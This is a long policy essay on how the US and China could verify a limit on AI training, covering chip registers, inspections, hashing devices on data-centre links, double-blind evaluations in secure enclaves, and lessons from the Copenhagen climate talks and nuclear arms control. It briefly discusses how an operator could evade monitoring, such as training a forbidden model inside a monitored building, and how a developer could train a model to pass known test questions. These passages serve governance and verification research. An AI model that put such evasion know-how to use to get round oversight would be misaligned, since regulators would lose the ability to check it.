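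In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked some of its suppliers to stop work on it. By December, Donald Trump had said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, and Nvidia was developing optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

The same technology could serve a treaty or an export ban, but the politics would be different. Under a treaty, both governments would agree to the checks and each could use them on the other. The American bill would instead have had an American company tell its own government where its chips were. China's complaint therefore does not show that it would refuse a register covering both countries.

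The dispute also exposed a technical problem that a treaty would not solve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from an AI governance group at Oxford University, explains that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Nvidia therefore could not have proved to China that a working H20 was free of backdoors, and Huawei would have the same difficulty proving this to the United States about its own chips.

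### Inspecting data centres

Human inspectors could begin almost immediately, since they need no new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, they would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The obstacle is that no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter American or Chinese AI data centres.

Inspectors can learn from counting chips how much computing a site could do, but not what it did. For that, the operator would keep a log of the work done on its chips, and inspectors would verify enough of it to show that too little computing was left over for a forbidden training run. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the limit on a training run were 10²⁷ operations, the operator would have to account for about a fifth of that work. If it were 10²⁵, the operator would have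 to account for more than 99%. In a country with several large data centres, operators would have to account for an even larger share, because the unexplained computing at different sites adds up.

Inspectors could reduce the paperwork by restricting what the chips can do. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering a user's question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cabling and would not need to see any code. This probably requires only small changes to existing equipment, but a company could not use those chips even for large training runs that the agreement allowed.

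Some evidence would require more access. Wasil and colleagues also consider inspections of AI developers, with interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. An inspector who reads a company's training code to check how much computing it used may also learn how the company trains its models. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector's memory can't be wiped afterwards, as a computer's can. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that a visit to a data centre does not expose the equipment.

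### Hardware built for verification

Special hardware could provide some of this evidence without showing it to a person. Building the monitoring into AI chips would be the most direct option, but new chips take years to design and to replace old ones, and each government would worry about what else the other's chip makers had put in them. Harack and colleagues think separate devices attached to a data centre's network would be quicker. They think engineers might develop and install these after as little as several months of concentrated work, using older, simpler chips that both sides could examine or even make together.

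Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed such a device. It would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and compute a "hash" of all the data that passed, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original. The check would work like this:

1. The device sends the hashes to the checker, while the operator keeps the data itself.
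2. Later, the checker picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The operator supplies the data to a secure facility that both sides trust. If the operator has changed anything, the hash no longer matches.
4. Computers at the facility repeat the declared work to see whether it produces the same result, and test whether the work was allowed.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A simple optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the checker, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the outcome. The checker learns little from the hashes beyond roughly how much data moved and when.

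Random checks are efficient because the number required does not depend on how much data there is:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. In the example with 100,000 chips and a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, a forbidden run would use about 0.8% of the year's computing. If every record covered the same amount of work, about 400 checks would have the same 96% chance of catching the run. The hard part is repeating the work, because AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice.

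Even with the device in place, the operator could train a forbidden model inside the building, although it should be unable to send the model out unnoticed through the monitored cables. People would have to watch the building to make sure it had no other connection. A check every three months might find the violation only after the model was finished, because 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ operations in a month.

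Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Other hardware is at a similar stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which combines network monitoring with repeated computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has a commercial interest in presenting verification hardware as promising, but the published failures should help outsiders judge the technology.

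Going from one rack to a data centre with 100,000 chips will take much more work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that proposals for international agreements depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of research. These forecasts have not been fairly tested, because neither the US nor the Chinese government has made that kind of effort.

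### A data centre that both sides trust

The checks on declared work need a site. An American company would not hand its model to a Chinese laboratory, and a Chinese official would have little reason to accept a test result from an American laboratory. Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments build a data centre together, probably in a neutral country. Both would inspect the equipment and guard the building, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. If either government feared an attack, it could have the right to erase everything.

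This data centre could also test what a model can do. The developer would supply the model and the other government the test questions, for example about making biological weapons. Software that both had approved would run the test and release only the agreed result. The developer would not learn the questions, which it could otherwise use to train the model to pass, and the other government would not see the model. The checker would first have to confirm that this was the model the developer actually used, for instance by comparing hashes.

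Sometimes the automatic tests would give unclear results and a person would have to look. Harack and colleagues imagine an assessor who studies the material inside the building and sends out a single yes or no. They suggest signalling the answer with flags that both sides could see from outside, so that no electronic message is needed. To protect the secrets, the assessor might have to accept limits on future jobs or, in an extreme case, live in isolation for years. They think most agreements could not rely on anything so drastic.

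Engineers have tried part of the idea on a small scale. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI tests. Both the model and the questions went into a "secure enclave", a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory. The enclave produced a signed hash of its software, so each side could confirm which program was running before it sent anything secret. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. These were the first tests to protect both a company's leading-edge model and another organisation's secret questions in this way. A trial two years earlier used an old public model and five sample questions.

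Trask and colleagues also report that the outside evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with openly available parts would have taken too much work. Google hosted the enclave on its cloud service, and also signed and verified the report on the software inside. The evaluators accepted this, but a rival government probably would not. The model was small and ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. According to Trask and colleagues, the legal agreements and code review were now the slowest part, rather than the computing.

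An enclave protects secrets only if the chip maker and the company hosting the computer don't work together to break in. In this test, Nvidia and Intel made the main chips, and Google hosted the computer. China would have had to trust three American companies, including the one its regulator had accused of selling chips with backdoors. A jointly guarded building would remove the need to trust the host but not the chip makers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

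In theory, a mathematical method called a "zero-knowledge proof" could replace some of this trust by letting a developer prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else. For large models, though, the method still takes far too much computing to be practical. Harack and colleagues think that governments could start building a joint data centre now, though some security problems have no public solution.

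Even a perfectly secure test would measure only the abilities its questions cover. MIRI notes that models are improving faster than researchers' ability to test them. If evaluators find no dangerous skill, the model might lack it, or they might have missed it. Ability tests also cannot show how much computing went into a model, so they would add to the checks on chips rather than replace them.

### Where the two governments stand

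By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were asking for tools of this kind. On 28 July, about 1,200 employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and that society might then need more time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also talked to the White House about building such tools for the government to use if necessary.

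The two governments began with something much smaller on 20 September, when American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The talks were part of wider consultations on trade, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) described them as the two countries' first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

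Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. According to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

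The two announcements were almost identical apart from the name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither announcement mentioned a limit on training or any outside check. Soon afterwards, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

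The incident channel would provide some transparency but no verification, because each government would decide what to report. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

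The clearest American statement about a limit that would need checking came from Vice President JD Vance, in a 2025 interview that Cankaya and colleagues quote. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know the answer, because China might carry on while the United States stopped. Verification is supposed to remove that uncertainty, but Vance did not propose any. China's clearest objection has been to tracking devices in chips from an American supplier, which leaves open whether China would accept checks that applied equally to both countries.

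The same inspection rules would expose the United States more than China, because American companies own most of the world's leading AI chips. Inspectors would spend more of their time in American data centres and see more American trade secrets. The United States could not ask for access to Chinese sites without persuading its own companies to open theirs.

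## What Copenhagen does and does not show about AI

China spent most of two weeks in Copenhagen refusing to let foreigners judge whether it had kept a voluntary climate target. Verifying a limit on AI training would require both governments to accept far more intrusive checks, such as chip registers, computing logs and inspectors in data centres. Writers who compare AI with climate diplomacy have reached both pessimistic and hopeful conclusions, and the events of 2009 partly support both.

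### The pessimistic and the hopeful argument

The pessimistic argument is that China balked at mild checks on its emissions in 2009, even though it and the United States faced a shared danger. A commitment on advanced AI would need stricter checks, so on this view the two countries are less likely to agree on one.

Different writers make parts of this argument, but none bases it on the verification dispute. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, calls the climate conferences a "bleak precedent" for AI diplomacy because they were slow and produced weak promises. The part about AI appears in *AI Dialogue with China*, which the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published a week before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. It argues that nobody could tell an AI research programme that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it, and that the United States should therefore talk to China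 but sign nothing. Its historical evidence comes from warships and biological weapons.

When the leaders met on the last evening at Copenhagen, they settled the wording on verification within hours, and outside scrutiny of China grew over the following years. The hopeful argument is that scrutiny under a weak AI clause might grow in the same way.

The closest published piece to this is *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay from the summer of 2026. Its writer, who has worked on climate for most of their career, thinks climate advocates were mostly wrong about China. Many saw it as a wrecker after Copenhagen, and it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. But that point is about clean energy, and the writer also warns against trusting China without verification. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana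 Palacio proposes combining the Paris Agreement's regular updates with the testing and limits of nuclear control. She doesn't discuss how the Copenhagen clause developed, so applying its history to AI is again an inference.

### Testing the premises

China resisted verification at Copenhagen, but only at first. It objected that its climate target was voluntary and owed to nobody, which would not be true of an AI treaty that bound both countries to the same duty. China also had little to gain by conceding in 2009, because American cuts depended on Congress. A government in that position may accept even stricter checks if it gets much more in return. This is an interpretation of the record, and no Chinese official gave this explanation.

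A limit on AI training needs stricter checks than the Copenhagen climate pledges did. Scher and Thiergart look for methods that could withstand governments spending billions of dollars to defeat them, and nobody at Copenhagen expected China to make that kind of effort to hide its coal use. A promise to report serious AI incidents would need much less checking.

The pessimistic argument is weakest where it assumes, usually without saying so, that states always find stricter checks harder to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors stand beside their nuclear missiles. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members cannot refuse a "challenge inspection" requested by another member, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Governing dual-use technologies*, predicts that governments will accept openness on AI roughly in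 proportion to the danger they see in it. If this is right, governments could find it easier to agree on strict checks for a frightening enough technology than on mild checks for coal.

The hopeful argument has weak points too. The leaders settled the wording in an evening because they left nearly all the practical questions for later, and nine years passed before other governments first questioned China in public. The growth in scrutiny also depended on nothing irreversible happening in the meantime. That was a fair assumption for emissions reports but may not be for AI.

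### Comparing the two problems

Both arguments treat emissions and AI as similar enough for one to predict the other. They differ in at least six ways that affect whether rivals can agree on checks:

| | China's emissions target in 2009 | A ceiling on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see without consent | Energy statistics with visible gaps; no satellite able to test the target | Large data centres, but not what the chips are doing |
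| What an inspector learns beyond compliance | Fuel use, industrial output and flaws in the statistics | Trade secrets, and possibly military and intelligence work |
| What a cheat gains over its rival | Somewhat cheaper energy | Possibly a lead in economic and military power |
| How fast the gain arrives | Over years | In weeks or months |
| How many parties must agree | 194, by consensus | Two to begin with, then others that make or host chips |
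| Whether the demander faces equal checks | The United States already accepted stricter ones | It would have to, and would have more to show |

**What outsiders can see.** An emissions inspector never needs to know why a factory burned coal, because a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whatever the purpose. With AI, the purpose matters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places data centres between two older cases that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared, missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

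*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access a state gives its rival to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack or overtake that state. It gives the example of Iraq after 1991. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes, but he lived in the palaces and the same office guarded his life. The CIA had also placed its own people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and American officials took this as proof that he had weapons.

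Aircraft between the two world wars are a closer parallel to AI. Factories that built civil aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so governments could verify limits on air forces only by sending in inspectors, as they had in defeated Germany. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". John Lee explained China's refusal in Copenhagen in much the same way, but Britain feared losing a war, while China mainly risked embarrassment from a review of its fuel tables.

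Daley points out that with AI, even a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Better analysis therefore makes it easier both to catch cheating and to spy. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying shares less, which leaves its rival in doubt. The rival then demands more access, which revives the fear.

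A country's relative gain is what it gains minus what its rival gains. Suppose an agreement makes two countries better off by 5 points each. If one cheats and gains 8 while the other gains 2, the honest country is still better off than with no agreement, but its rival has gained 6 points more. A government that cared only about its own gain might sign despite the risk of cheating, but one that feared its rival's lead would not.

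Concern about relative gains played some part in 2009, since American senators worried about losing jobs to China if it did not keep its promises. That concern dominates the debate over AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists in Washington helped to reverse a push for regulation by warning that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. China backed away from its own stricter proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to its security. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is sympathetic to a climate-style treaty but concedes that both countries may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions.

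Coe and Vaynman's model shows why the size of the prize matters so much. Leaving aside the discount they apply to future gains, an agreement can hold only if:

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the agreement ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × value of success − cost of cheating

A state's cheating becomes known if its rival detects it, or if it succeeds and the state reveals its new strength. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attempt to cheat uses resources worth 1 and has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period, and that the agreement is worth 4. If success is worth 20, the rival has to detect about 17% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded to deter cheating. If success is worth 50, it has to detect all of them, and above 50 no amount of monitoring is enough. An inspector can raise the chance of detection, but only if the inspected state can tolerate what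 else the inspector learns.

A country gains little by secretly burning extra coal, but it might gain a great deal by secretly training a much better AI model. Nobody knows how long its lead would last, and Daley thinks whether the US and China have anything to bargain over depends on that. If a lead would soon disappear, both may want warning of what the other is training, but if it could become permanent, the country in front has little reason to accept monitoring.

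An AI agreement has an advantage over a climate agreement because fewer parties must agree. A handful of governments blocked the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord, but none of them could block a treaty between the United States and China. The climate writer also contrasts billions of emitters with a few leading laboratories and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. Daley cautions that a two-country agreement would still need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. Having fewer parties also makes each violation more damaging, since an AI treaty between two rivals would collapse if either broke it, while most of the climate effort continues when one of 194 countries breaks its promise.

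**Whether the country demanding checks faces them equally.** The United States gave up almost nothing by demanding verification at Copenhagen, but equal inspections under an AI treaty would expose it more than they would expose China. It faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, US officials then concluded that they could not accept the same inspections at home.

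Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) solved the problem of intrusive inspections by asking for less. The Americans limited the most intrusive inspections to one production site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, puts the United States and China on equal terms. Each would run its own verification of the other, and the draft borrows language from older missile treaties that bars a party from interfering with national technical means such as satellites. Equal rights would answer a complaint about one-sided demands, but verification would still expose one country more than the other.

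### Six training runs between two reports

Under the Paris Agreement, countries report on their emissions every 24 months. Suppose governments copied that schedule for AI, and a developer needed four months to train a leading model:

24 months ÷ 4 months per run = 6 runs

A government could complete six forbidden training runs of four months each between two reports, using what it learned from each to improve the next. The delay would be longer if the reports' data were as old as the data in climate reports. China's December 2024 report covered emissions only up to the end of 2021, 36 months earlier, which is long enough for nine such runs.

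A false emissions figure does much less harm in that time. When China revised its coal statistics in 2015, the change added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its emissions for 2013. By the IPCC's best estimate, the world warms by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes:

0.925 billion tonnes ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes × 0.45°C = about 0.0004°C

If China had deliberately hidden that amount for one year, the effect on global temperature would have been too small to measure, and other countries would have had years to find the undercount and ask for more cuts. An undercount that lasted for decades would matter more, but it would also affect many reports, giving other countries more chances to find it.

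The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It handles this problem by basing its inspection intervals on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The intervals are typically one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Some critics think these are too long now that enrichment is faster.

By the same rule, checks on four-month training runs would have to come well within four months. A large data centre could exceed a low ceiling in days, so enforcing one would require continuous monitoring. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants the chips to report during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity.

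### How states came to accept nuclear inspections

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how states negotiated nuclear inspections, how well the inspections worked and what they cost. The nuclear history resembles the climate one in one respect: states accepted weak checks long before strong ones.

The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, but expanded during the 1960s to all the nuclear sites a country declared. Inspectors got broad powers to look for secret sites only in the 1990s, after the discovery that Iraq had nearly built a bomb in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. The agency now routinely uses short-notice inspections. According to an official history that Baker quotes, governments would once have seen these as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

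The United States and the Soviet Union followed a similar path. Their first limits on missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means because the Soviets rejected inspectors as spies. They accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and in 1991 for the long-range missiles that mattered most to both. At a few missile factories, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked large objects leaving the gates. Under a later treaty, New START, the country being inspected covered its warheads with soft material so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

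Inspections came 15 years after the first missile agreement, and China's first report under the Paris rules came 15 years after Copenhagen. The match is a coincidence, but it weakens the idea that arms control offers AI a much faster route than climate diplomacy did. Arms control is still evidence that rivals can eventually agree to far stricter checks.

Equal treatment also helped. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their power industries at a disadvantage, and they accepted them partly because the nuclear powers volunteered their own civilian plants for inspection. The United States might similarly improve its chances of getting China to accept inspections by opening some American data centres to inspectors first.

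The direct costs of nuclear verification were modest. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, and the main American and Russian treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. He estimates that inspecting AI data centres would be about as expensive and disruptive as nuclear inspections, or less so, provided the rules covered only very large training runs and engineers first found affordable ways to check the chips without exposing secrets.

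Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, but those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker versions of the IAEA's system missed secret nuclear work in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. The agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites, and a body looking for hidden data centres would probably need such tips too.

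Negotiators on AI who cannot agree on verification may have to choose between promising less and verifying less. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. The two governments never agreed on a number, and later that year they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The leaders in Copenhagen instead kept China's whole target in the Accord and weakened verification of that target.

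R Street Institute gives two further historical warnings. Japan left the system of naval limits in 1934 and built as it liked, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and secretly built a huge arsenal of them. R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification, but that explains only the Soviet one. Japan left openly, and Coe and Vaynman quote the British navy's view that inspectors were "clearly unnecessary" for counting large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that the United States later rejected one proposal for inspections, to protect company secrets. The Soviet case is a good reason not to sign an AI treaty without checks, but it is weak evidence that checks cannot work.

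A deeper objection is that China in the 2020s differs from the Soviet Union of the 1980s. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Yet the Soviet Union also wanted a different world order and still signed the INF Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, notes more specifically that China has not indicated whether it thinks arms control short of reductions could improve its security. But *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on China and AI treaties, points out that the IAEA already conducts inspections in China alongside Chinese regulators.

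The analogy has technical limits too. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, and a bomb always needs a minimum amount of them. Computing has no such fixed minimum, so inspectors could count every chip correctly and still enforce an outdated limit. Baker adds that governments have treated AI security as a relatively low priority, so they are less willing to pay for intrusive checks than they were with nuclear weapons.

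Agreements can also collapse after decades of successful inspections, because even good verification cannot hold a government to an agreement it no longer wants. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### Which precedent fits which AI commitment

"An AI agreement" could mean anything from a telephone line to a ban, and these need different models:

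| Commitment | Closest precedent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents, or publish safety plans | Copenhagen and Paris | Governments can start with their own reports and questions from others, and late answers are still useful |
| Declare large data centres and chips | IAEA safeguards | Inspectors compare a declared inventory with what they find |
| Give notice of large training runs | US–Soviet missile treaties | Two rivals exchange data and each checks the other |
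| Keep training below a ceiling | IAEA safeguards with powers to look for secret sites | One hidden site could defeat the agreement |
| Never build a model with certain dangerous skills | Biological weapons, as a warning | Permitted and forbidden work look much alike |

These pairings are a judgement based on the comparison above, though some of the literature supports them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. She rated a public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. She rated voluntary reports by AI companies as moderately feasible. She gave a low rating to a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, because no international body has the power to demand one.

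Her ratings suggest following a similar order to the climate record, with voluntary disclosure first and compulsory declarations later. The danger is that governments stop at disclosure. A Copenhagen-style clause could reasonably start an incident channel, but it would be almost useless for enforcing a ceiling on training, because nobody in the climate process can establish whether a country's underlying figures are true. To avoid stalling at disclosure, Baker advises giving the first system flexible powers, so that inspectors can do more without a new treaty. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA could immediately use some powers it already had, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer.

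### Reasoning from one summit

Copenhagen is only one case, and the lesson depends largely on which case one chooses. In Paris in 2015, the same two countries discussed the same subject and agreed to expert review. People remember Copenhagen because it disappointed them, so it is a biased sample of how rivals negotiate over verification.

Copenhagen is also a poor example of verification blocking an agreement, because its weak outcome had mostly other causes.

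China's behaviour in 2009 also gives little reason to favour one forecast over the other. China refused at first and then accepted soft wording. A government that would never allow foreigners into its AI data centres might well have done the same, and so might one that would allow them in for a good enough return.

One case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. Copenhagen and what followed show that China will sometimes let foreigners examine its domestic policies, and that a sovereignty objection is not always final. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows that a country that fights for verification may not stay to use it. The arms control record is a better guide to how often rivals accept intrusive checks on something they think could decide a war. Coe and Vaynman examined arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries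 and found that agreements with inspections were rare.
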